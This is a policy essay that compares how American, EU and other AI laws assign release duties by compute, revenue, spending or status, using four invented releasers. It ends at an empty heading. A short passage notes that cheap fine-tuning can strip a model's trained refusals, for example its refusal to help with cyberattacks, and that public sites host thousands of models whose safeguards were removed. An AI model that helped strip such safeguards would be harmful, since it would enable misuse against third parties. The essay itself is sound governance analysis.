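# Whether legal duties for AI model releases should depend on the releaser's size or status

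## What does it mean for a duty to depend on who releases a model?

Laws on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) place duties on some of the people and organisations that release AI models. These duties range from testing a model for dangerous abilities to publishing a safety plan. Laws also differ in whom they cover. Some apply only to companies above a certain revenue or spending, and some exempt universities, open-source projects or private individuals. People disagree about whether duties should be based on who releases a model, and much of the dispute depends on a few technical facts about how people make models and pass them on.

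### Models, weights and releases

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The models at issue here are general-purpose, so the same one can draft a letter, write software and describe a photograph. Developers train a model on an enormous quantity of data instead of programming its behaviour line by line. The model is a network of simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of each connection to improve the outputs. These strengths are numbers called the model's weights. For most purposes the weights are the model, so anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run it.

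Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define a model release as making a trained model available for others to use, study, modify or build into their own systems. Under that definition, a company can release a model by keeping the weights on its own computers and selling access through an app or a programming interface. It can also publish the weights for anyone to download, run and modify, which makes the model open-weight. Some companies take a middle course and let customers adjust a model without handing it over, while a few developers go further and publish their training data and code as well as the weights. People often call any downloadable model "open source", but most come without the data and code that would justify the name. For similar reasons, *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of open-weight models and the rules for them, objects to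 simply dividing models into open and closed.

A releaser is anyone who makes a model available in any of these ways, and the developer is whoever trains it. They are usually the same company when the model is offered as a paid service, but often not when its weights are open.

The two forms of release differ most when something goes wrong. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published a language model, WizardLM 2, then deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people had downloaded the model and reposted it on public hosting sites. Microsoft could do nothing about those copies. In contrast, the AI company Anthropic kept its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on hosted services, so it was able to obey when the US government ordered it on 12 June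 2026 to cut off access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would disable both models for every customer, and a US official confirmed the order to Bloomberg for *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Access came back on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

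Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open release one-directional, because a company can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. The developer also can't see what people do with the model, and a repair reaches only users who choose to install it. Hosting sites can take copies down, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual wrongdoers, though a determined person will find a copy elsewhere or will have kept one. A duty to monitor or withdraw a model can therefore be effective after a hosted release, but with open weights nearly everything useful the developer can do comes before release.

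### What it costs to make a model, and to change one

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A single chip performing 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26, so developers run tens or hundreds of thousands of chips in parallel for weeks or months. Bengio and colleagues estimate that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

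Changing an existing model is far cheaper than building a new one. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller set of examples, perhaps to draft medical notes or to handle a language that the original developer neglected. It can also remove the model's trained refusals to help with, say, a cyberattack. Tse and colleagues note that even fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data sometimes weakens a model's safeguards by accident.

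Distillation is a related shortcut in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and the student picks up some of the teacher's abilities. Bengio and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reportedly spent about $10,000 fine-tuning one model on the outputs of another, and researchers who succeeded with as few as 1,000 examples. Because distillation needs a teacher, it cannot advance beyond the best existing models. But it needs only the teacher's outputs, so it also works on models offered as paid services, and models already distilled from a hosted model still work after the company switches it off.

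Together, these techniques make a releaser's spending a weaker guide to what its model can do. Somebody had to spend a fortune to develop a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day), but the person who puts a version of it online may have spent almost nothing.

### What can set off a duty

A trigger is the fact that brings a person or company under a legal duty. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, sort AI regulation by whether it targets organisations, models or uses. An entity-based trigger is a fact about the organisation. Ball and Ramakrishnan advocate this approach and suggest using yearly spending on AI research or on compute. A model-based trigger is a fact about the model, such as its training compute or its score on a test of dangerous abilities. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, relied on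 a training run of more than 10^26 operations. Recent American laws combine the two types by pairing compute with revenue.

A conduct rule, by contrast, forbids or requires an act regardless of who does it, so nobody has to measure the offender's size before applying it. For example, identity fraud and the distribution of child sexual abuse material are crimes whether a corporation or a teenager commits them, with or without AI.

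Most of the measuring uses thresholds. The fullest classification of them is in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the same governor requested in the month of his veto. The report defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and applies more scrutiny to anything above it. It describes four families of thresholds and pairs each with a precedent from outside AI.

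| Threshold | Example for AI | Precedent elsewhere | Kind of trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-level | Number of employees | US workplaces with 10 or fewer employees need not keep certain injury logs | Entity-based |
| Cost-level | Compute cost of developing a model | US clean-air permits for plants that emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year | Model-based, if the law counts one model at a time |
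| Model-level | Score on a test of finding software flaws | Limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products | Model-based |
| Impact-level | Number of commercial users | Stricter EU rules for online platforms with 45 million monthly users | Either, depending on whose users the law counts |

The last column of the table does not come from Bommasani and colleagues. In the cost row, they include training compute, which is reasonable because compute is mostly spending on chips and electricity. But a training run is specific to one model, while a total AI budget covers the whole company. A threshold of $100 million spent on one model would therefore apply to different developers than a threshold of $100 million in yearly AI spending.

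Bommasani and colleagues suggest that lawmakers first look for a criterion that fits the law's purpose. Headcount or revenue makes sense if the aim is to protect start-ups, but if the aim is to prevent misuse of a dangerous ability, the natural criterion is the ability itself. The choice also depends on when and how easily each quantity can be measured. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, but test results are available only once the model exists and user numbers only after release, which is too late for a duty about how to train it. Some quantities are hard to define, and some are hard for outsiders to check. A New York AI law let firms decide whether it applied to them, and many decided that it did not.

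Bommasani and colleagues oppose generic developer-level thresholds. Leading AI companies can have few employees, DeepSeek showed that a fairly small firm can build a hugely influential model, and a revenue threshold may cover a large, long-established industrial company that is only experimenting with AI. These objections apply to crude measures of size and leave room for measures tied to AI, such as AI spending. Bommasani and colleagues are also wary of training compute, which they would use only as a first filter. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) explains that regulators care about ability, and that compute, revenue and spending are proxies that are easier to write into a rule. Training compute has also become a less reliable proxy, because models now gain a good deal from extra computation while they work on a request. Yet *Beyond Training* (2026) found that every compute-based regime in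 its survey counts operations during training and none attaches a duty to operations at the time of use.

A rule triggered by a model's properties can still act as a size exemption. Toner and Fist, who ran early workshops on how to define frontier AI, observed that a high compute threshold exempts smaller developers because only rich ones can pay for the training run. They found this attractive because it would help competition. The exemption covers small developers who train from scratch, but whether it covers someone who modifies a finished model depends on whether the law counts the computing operations used to train the original model or only those used to modify it.

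### Size, status and how much is owed

The term "small developer" conflates size and status, which a statute has to keep separate. Size is a quantity, such as revenue, spending, staff or users, and a releaser can cross a size threshold from one year to the next. Status is the kind of releaser, such as a commercial, academic, non-profit or open-source developer, or a private individual. Status doesn't determine size, since a non-profit can be far larger than a two-person company. Even a single measure of size can mislead. A research university with a hospital may take in billions of dollars a year while its AI group has only a modest grant, so the result of a revenue test depends on whether it is applied to the university or to the group that trained the model.

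A threshold can determine whether a law applies to a releaser at all, or how much a law that already applies requires of it. US businesses with less than $500,000 in yearly revenue, for instance, fall outside one test for coverage under federal wage-and-hour law, including its record-keeping duties. A US bank with $200 billion in assets, by contrast, is already regulated, but at $250 billion it faces heavier scrutiny from the Federal Reserve. People who argue about "exempting" small AI developers sometimes mean a full exemption and sometimes only lighter duties, and an objection to one may not apply to the other.

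### Four releasers

Four invented cases will help to show what each rule catches.

The large company has $20 billion in yearly revenue. It has spent $30 billion on AI over three years and trained a model using 5 x 10^26 operations.

The funded lab has no revenue. Its backers have given it $2 billion to spend, and it has trained a model using 2 x 10^26 operations. Like the company, it could sell access to the model or publish the weights.

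The university group publishes the weights of a model that it trained with 10^24 operations, a five-hundredth of the company's figure.

The individual downloads a frontier-scale open-weight model, which another developer trained with more than 10^26 operations, fine-tunes it for a few hundred dollars and uploads the result. If a rented chip costs $2 an hour and performs 4 x 10^14 useful operations a second, $300 buys about 2 x 10^20 operations, or one five-hundred-thousandth of 10^26. Serious retraining would cost more, because the largest open-weight models still take substantial compute and skill to run and fine-tune, as Tse and colleagues caution. Still, people commonly upload altered models. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted thousands of models without their safeguards on one site.

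The table runs the four through some simple rules. The dollar lines are round numbers for illustration and come from no statute.

| Who owes the duty? | Large company | Funded lab | University group | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone with yearly revenue above $1 billion | Yes | No | Only if the whole university's income counts | No |
| Anyone who has spent over $1 billion on AI | Yes | Yes | No | No |
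| Anyone whose own training run passed 10^26 operations | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Anyone who releases a model with over 10^26 operations behind it, whoever performed them | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Everyone, under a rule against releasing a model without certain safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The funded lab is exempt if the law measures size by revenue but covered if it measures size by spending. Even under a spending measure, the lab could still be exempt if it is a non-profit and the law excludes non-profits. The individual's case is harder because no measure of that person's own resources will cover them. A rule that counts the original developer's operations will, but it treats someone with a $300 budget as the maker of a frontier model. Bommasani and colleagues note that lawmakers may want different obligations for the original developer and for those who modify its model, but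 they don't settle what the difference should be.

The company can afford far more than the individual, but what they have made available to strangers may be nearly equal, and only the individual's version can't be withdrawn. What should each of the four owe, and why?

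## Whom do American laws and bills cover?

Since 2024, American legislators have used several tests to decide which AI developers to cover. The first test is nearly always a training run of more than 10^26 operations, but the bills and laws differ on the second. California's first bill used the cost of the run. Later laws in California, New York and Illinois use the developer's revenue, and a House bill of July 2026 uses revenue and AI spending together. Large companies are above all of these thresholds and university groups are below all of them, so the choice of test matters most to funded labs. The laws and bills also don't cover individuals, because of how their definitions are worded.

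### California's move from cost to revenue

California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024), covered a model if training it took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices, regardless of the developer's income. At the rental price in the individual's case ($2 an hour per chip), 10^26 operations cost about $139 million, so a run just over the compute threshold would also have exceeded the cost threshold. If the price fell below about $1.44 an hour, the same run would cost less than $100 million and the bill would no longer cover the model, even though it would be just as capable.

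Under SB 1047, people who fine-tuned someone else's model would have counted as developers only if they used at least 3 x 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. Otherwise, the altered copy would have counted as a derivative of the original, and the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that derivatives did not pose unreasonable risks of catastrophic harm. Whoever published the underlying weights would therefore have had duties because of people like the individual with a $300 budget, who would have had none. This is one reason why supporters of open-weight models disliked the bill.

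Before training began, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the means to shut the model down completely. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists further duties: risk assessments and reasonable safeguards before release, third-party audits, and a ban on releasing or using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. A new state agency, the Board of Frontier Models, would have overseen these duties.

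Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. That objection applies to any size threshold, yet the bill he signed a year later, SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), kept the 10^26 figure and added a second measure of size. Its duties are much lighter than those in the vetoed bill. It bans no release, and mostly requires developers to publish information and follow safety plans they write themselves.

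SB 53 covers "frontier developers", which it defines as "a person" who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) with more than 10^26 operations. A person in law can be a company, a university or a human being, so status alone exempts nobody. A frontier developer becomes a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

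An earlier version of the bill set that figure at $100 million, and legislators raised it to $500 million before the final vote. The increase helped frontier developers with revenues between the two figures, but not the funded lab, whose revenue is below both. The rule on affiliates stops a corporation from avoiding the threshold by moving its AI work into a subsidiary without sales. It doesn't affect the lab, because investors who don't control the lab are not its affiliates, however rich they are.

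A revenue test also lags behind a company's growth. A start-up that releases its first frontier model in February and earns $2 billion by December stays in the lower tier until January, after most of the year's releases are out.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model, with details such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and it must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a safety framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. It must summarise its risk assessments in the release report and regularly tell the state about risks from models it uses internally.

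The revenue threshold also determines who can be fined. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but its penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. If the funded lab released its model without a report, it would break the law but face no fine under that clause.

SB 53's findings acknowledge the gap below its thresholds, stating that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require more legislation. A bill before the Illinois General Assembly repeats this almost word for word. By January 2027 and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update SB 53's definitions, though only the legislature can change them.

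The law took effect in January 2026, and its definitions spread quickly. Besides New York and Illinois, Utah considered a bill with the same two figures, 10^26 operations and $500 million. It passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate after the White House called it unfixable, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026) argue that how California implements SB 53 affects AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. The spread of the law's definitions supports their claim as far as coverage is concerned. California no longer regards transparency as enough, and in November 2026 it published recommendations for further legislation, including safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers, as Varona (2026) reported in *Newsom Pitches Calif.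 As AI Safety Leader With Framework*.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for training frontier models. The funded lab's run of 2 x 10^26 operations would cost about $280 million at the rental price above, so the lab would have had the same duties as the large company. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. The amended act follows California's structure and reserves the heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, which moves the lab to the lower tier even though its model and budget are the same.

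The 2025 text had two other provisions that SB 53 lacks. First, it counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million, even if its own training run used far fewer than 10^26 operations. Second, an accredited college or university was not a large developer "to the extent" that it was engaging in academic research. That wording made the exemption depend on activity as well as status, so a university that sold access to a model could not have relied on the exemption for that business.

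The university group in our example doesn't need such a clause, because its model used a hundredth of the threshold compute. The clause would matter to a university that trained a much larger model. In California, a university that used more than 10^26 operations would be a frontier developer, and it would be a large frontier developer if the whole university's revenue exceeded $500 million.

Illinois's SB 315 uses the same tiers and adds an independent audit. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares the three state laws and finds that all three cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Several of the differences in the table below come from the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), which was written while SB 315 awaited the governor's signature. The start dates come from Tam's *United States: Emerging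 Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, which also notes that Connecticut has passed a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on each new frontier model | All frontier developers | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Report of a critical safety incident | All, usually within 15 days | All, within 72 hours | All, within 72 hours |
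| Published safety framework | Large only | Large only | Large only |
| Filings on ownership and business details | None | Large only | Large only |
| Independent audit | None | None | Large only, every year from 2028 |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Audits from 2028 |

In all three states, a developer has duties only if it passes the compute threshold, and it must have a safety plan only if it also passes the $500 million revenue threshold. The revenue threshold matters more with each new duty that a state adds for large developers. Critics also object to it on economic grounds.

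### Congress and the lab without revenue

The first federal proposal of this kind was narrower than the state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Its heavier duties began at $500 million in revenue, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, and ArcaMax reported that the figure referred to the previous calendar year. This matched California's rule. The draft also required more than $50 million in revenue before a developer counted as a frontier developer, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted, while the state laws have no such minimum.

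That floor would have completely exempted the funded lab. The draft would also have barred states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, which probably include SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. If so, the lab would have lost its few state duties and gained no federal ones. It could have trained a model twice the size of the threshold and published the weights without notifying anyone.

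*Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), an essay on the two federal bills, calls this gap the "Ilya loophole". The name refers to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI whose later company, Safe Superintelligence, raised billions of dollars before it had a product to sell. The objection is that revenue measures how well a company sells, while a model's danger depends on what went into it and what it can do. A lab can raise money for years on the promise of a single powerful system, and a revenue test will miss it throughout that time.

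Open weights make the problem worse. Revenue might roughly indicate how many people use a hosted model, but a developer that gives its weights away can have millions of users and no sales. A revenue test is therefore least informative about open-weight releases, which nobody can reverse.

On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the frontier-model part of their draft as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Their announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), describes the framework as risk-based, with tiers based on the developer's size. The bill removes the $50 million floor for the lowest tier and adds AI spending to the tests for the upper two tiers.

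| Tier | Money test, over the previous 36 months | Main duties that the tier adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Report on each new or substantially modified frontier model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Published safety framework; yearly independent audit; registration with the Commerce Department; regular reports on risks from internal use |
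| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation, with a report at least every six months |

Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it. An auditor checks whether a large developer has followed its own framework. Only very large developers must hire a verification organisation, which judges whether the framework and the developer's precautions are good enough. *Congress moves at tech pace* puts about five companies in that tier.

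The bill counts as spending any money that a developer has paid or owes for AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation, however the accounts classify it. Both the revenue and spending totals include affiliates. The calculation is repeated on the first day of every month, so a fast-growing company becomes a large developer sooner than it would under California's yearly test. It then has at least 90 days to comply.

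*Congress moves at tech pace* credits the FRONTIER Act with closing the loophole, and the bill does improve matters by bringing the funded lab back into the lowest tier. It also lowers the revenue threshold for large developers to $50 million over 36 months, which averages less than $17 million a year, about a thirtieth of the June figure. A lab that had spent $1 billion could not stay out of the large tier for long once it started selling in earnest.

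But a lab that sells nothing still falls outside the definition of a large frontier developer, which requires a developer to meet "both" of its tests. The funded lab could therefore spend its entire $2 billion and remain in the lowest tier. It would have to publish a report when it released a model, but it would not need a safety framework, an audit or registration.

The purpose of the revenue test is unclear. Every developer it applies to has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Among those that have also spent $1 billion on AI, the test excludes from the large tier only developers that earned $50 million or less in three years, such as the funded lab. The spending test already excludes start-ups with little money. Deleting the revenue test from the large tier would close the gap without adding any duties for developers that had spent less than $1 billion.

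The bill does not define gross revenues, so the lab might accidentally cross the revenue threshold through interest income. Interest at 4 percent on $2 billion is $80 million a year, more than the bill requires over three years. Company accounts usually list such interest separately from sales, so the lab probably remains below the threshold, but a sentence in the bill's definitions would settle the question.

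The lowest tier's release report must include each assessment of catastrophic risk that the developer conducted under its safety framework, along with the results. But the funded lab has no duty to write a framework, and if it has none, it can apparently leave that part of the report empty and still comply with the law.

The two-part test also affects companies with high revenue. An industrial company with $10 billion in yearly revenue that trained one frontier model and spent $400 million on AI over three years would be a large frontier developer in California but an ordinary one under the FRONTIER Act. This partly answers the objection of Bommasani and colleagues that revenue thresholds catch established firms that are only experimenting. How good an answer it is depends on the model, because the company's experiment has still produced one above the same compute threshold that applies to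 other frontier developers.

Still, the federal bill's lowest tier is stricter than California's. Any frontier developer that breaks the FRONTIER Act's transparency rules risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately, so the funded lab could be fined for a missing report. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict any frontier developer's work on a model, or its release, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Because this power does not depend on revenue or spending, the government could stop the funded lab in an emergency, although it would have received less information beforehand from the lab than from a large developer.

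The bill lets a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The official must consider at least every two years whether an increase is warranted. Yet the official must also set each threshold so that the definitions include the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, and must take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency, which let developers reach a given ability with less compute. If developers could reach a dangerous ability with 5 x 10^25 operations, these criteria would justify a lower compute threshold, but only Congress could enact one.

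The one-way rule protects small developers from an official who might extend the law to them without a vote. It also deals with inflation and with the problem that ordinary models may eventually pass a fixed compute line. But Congress did not have to make the rule one-way, since SB 1047 would have let a state agency revise the compute figure in either direction.

### Rival bills and other lines

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that the full text had yet to appear. The July bill would have blocked new state duties on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting, while the revision would leave more protective state laws in place. Under the revision, a state could require a safety framework from the funded lab even if the federal law did not.

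Two stronger proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the bipartisan SAFE AI Act, followed in early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with the revised FRONTIER Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. FRONTIER would set no binding federal safety standards. MONITOR would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and SAFE would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government standards.

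Their comparison concerns what the bills would require, and the sponsors of SAFE also stress its powers. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) refers to "frontier labs" without giving a threshold. But coverage matters more as duties become heavier. A lab just below SB 53's threshold avoids some paperwork, whereas a lab just below a licensing law's threshold can release a model that its slightly larger competitor would need permission to release.

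SAFE's liability rule raises the related problem of who counts as the developer of an altered model. According to Hashim and colleagues, the rule would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If the term "developer" means whoever ran the original training, a lab may have to pay for harm caused by a version whose safeguards a stranger removed. If the term includes the stranger, the victim may win a judgment against somebody with no money.

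Anthropic has proposed a lower compute threshold, counting models above 10^25 operations as frontier models, in a draft bill that it circulated in Congress and that *Politico* published in October 2026. The investor David Sacks, who served as President Trump's AI adviser, replied that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", though he accepted that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his post.

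Sacks has a point about cost. At the same rental price as before, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. If the threshold stays fixed, cheaper chips will bring more companies over it every year. "Most of Silicon Valley" is still an exaggeration, since most technology companies use models that others have trained, and even the university group's model used only about a tenth of that computation.

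A low coverage threshold also doesn't necessarily make a law strict. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers the same draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. He and Sacks can both be right, because Sacks is worried about how many developers the draft covers and Hashim about what it would let the government do to them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since published a tougher outline. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), it includes risk assessments before training, evaluators inside companies and government power to block unsafe models.

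Representative Pramila Jayapal would measure a company by its market value. Under her proposed charter system, which borrows from the supervision of national banks, an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need permission from Congress to operate, while a smaller one would apply to a new federal authority. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) points out that the framework does not define an "AI company". Market value has a clear advantage over revenue because investors put a price on a lab long before it has customers. A company whose backers have paid $2 billion for part of it would meet the threshold, but a non-profit lab that received the same sum as a gift has no shares to value.

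### The four releasers under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act

The table shows how California's law and the July version of the FRONTIER Act apply to the four releasers, assuming that the funded lab has spent more than $1 billion and that interest does not count as revenue.

| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Large company | Large frontier developer: release and incident reports, safety framework, possible fines | Very large frontier developer: the same kinds of duty, plus registration, yearly audit and continuing outside assessment |
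| Funded lab | Frontier developer: release and incident reports, no fine under the penalty clause | Frontier developer: release and incident reports, possible fines and emergency orders |
| University group | No duties | No duties |
| Individual | No duties | Almost certainly no duties |

The university group is not covered because its model is too small. The individual's model took more than 10^26 operations to train, and both texts include the original training run as well as later fine-tuning in the total that determines whether a model is a frontier model. On a natural reading, the individual has therefore uploaded a frontier model, but is exempt because they do not meet the separate definition of a frontier developer.

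SB 53 requires that a frontier developer has trained the model, or started to, and that the compute "the person has used, or intends to use" itself meets the 10^26-operation specification. The individual has used about 2 x 10^20 operations, and somebody else used the rest. Because the condition covers only the person's own computing, the individual is not a frontier developer, even though the file on the website is a frontier model.

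The FRONTIER Act is less precise. It covers an "entity" that has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold. The easiest reading is that the entity must have used that quantity itself, which gives the same result as in California. But the clause on counting computing power includes fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", without requiring that the same developer made that model. A prosecutor could argue that fine-tuning is training, that the total for the finished model is above 10^26, and that the individual has therefore trained a frontier model. The summary from Trahan's office makes this argument a little easier, because it describes a frontier developer simply as an entity that has trained "such a model".

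The argument would probably fail. If it succeeded, anyone who adapted a large open-weight model to draft medical notes would have to publish a federal transparency report, and nothing suggests that the sponsors wanted that. The word "entity" is also an obstacle, because the bill elsewhere refers to "each person or entity" that applies for a licence as a verification organisation, which suggests that its drafters did not think of a private individual as an entity. The FRONTIER Act might not cover an individual who managed to perform 10^26 operations, whereas SB 53 would, because it uses the word "person".

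The original developer does not have to answer for the individual's version either. It must report only on the model it releases itself. The FRONTIER Act treats releasing the weights of a previously hosted model as an example of a substantial modification, so the developer must report again if the release calls for a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk. After that, other people's changes create no further reporting duty for the original developer. SB 1047's rule on derivatives would have required the developer to take reasonable care about such changes in advance, but neither of the later texts has a similar rule.

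Emergency orders have the same limit. Trahan's office describes them as orders against a frontier developer, and as the only way a federal actor may restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Taken literally, this means the Secretary could order the original developer to stop distributing its model but could not use the power against the individual's altered copy. No other federal official could restrict that copy on the same grounds either.

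The definitions can produce a frontier model without a frontier developer. Suppose one lab publishes a model trained with 9 x 10^25 operations, and a second lab downloads it and trains it with another 2 x 10^25. The total of 1.1 x 10^26 makes the result a frontier model, though neither lab reached the threshold alone. If each lab counts only its own computing, as SB 53's wording implies, the second lab can publish the finished model without a report, and so can anyone who later removes its safeguards.

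## How do the European Union, South Korea and China treat small releasers?

The European Union's AI Act has no revenue or spending threshold for developers of AI models. It applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market, and its duties increase with the model's compute and abilities. The funded lab, which avoids most duties in California and under the FRONTIER Act, therefore has the same duties in Europe as the large company. Many smaller releasers still avoid most of the act's duties, but for reasons largely unrelated to their size. South Korea uses size for one narrow purpose, and China's rules depend on whether someone offers a service to the public.

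### Who counts as a provider

Under the EU's AI Act, the party responsible for a general-purpose model is its provider, which can be any "natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body" that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A natural person is a human being, so someone working alone can be a provider, wherever they live and whether or not they charge for the model.

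The definition applies only when the provider supplies the model "in the course of a commercial activity". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list uploading a model to a public repository as an example of placing it on the market, but give no test for when a free upload is commercial. They refer to the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product law, under which the answer depends on the facts of each case and a non-profit can act commercially. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

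Some small actors may not expect to count as providers. When a loose collaboration builds and publishes a model, its coordinator is usually the provider. If a developer outside Europe clearly excludes the EU market, but a European start-up builds the model into its app anyway, the start-up becomes the model's provider. A firm with three employees could therefore take on the duties for a frontier model that it did not help train.

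### The compute thresholds

Under the guidelines, a model is normally general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. At the rental price used earlier, 10^23 operations cost about $140,000, a thousandth of the cost of reaching the American threshold. The compute threshold is only indicative. A model that only plays chess or transcribes speech is not general-purpose however much compute its training took, and a model trained with less than 10^23 operations can still count as general-purpose if its abilities are unusually broad.

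The European Commission had proposed a different figure when it consulted on the guidelines. It changed the figure because several of its reference models below 10^23 came from academic groups and research non-profits, which had trained them only for research, and it judged these models unrepresentative of what the act should cover. The developers' status therefore helped to set a threshold that refers only to the model.

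Above the next threshold, 10^25 operations, the act presumes that a model has "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most advanced models. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed or will cross the threshold, so notice may be due before training begins. The provider may argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests, but the duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. Safeguards do not support that argument, because the Commission treats them as a way of meeting the duties rather than as grounds for exemption.

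Neither figure appears to have changed. The download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) has only the July 2025 version. The Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces the act as amended to 27 July 2026, keeps the presumption at 10^25.

Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, called that threshold outdated and reported that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. However, an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The Commission can raise or lower the threshold without a new act of parliament,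 whereas the American official under the FRONTIER Act could only raise it.

Cheaper computing will bring more small developers over the EU's threshold each year, as it would with the 10^25 threshold that Anthropic proposed for American law. A start-up that spends the roughly $14 million needed to reach the EU's threshold on a model well behind the frontier must accept the full systemic-risk duties or persuade the Commission that they should not apply.

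### When a modifier becomes a provider

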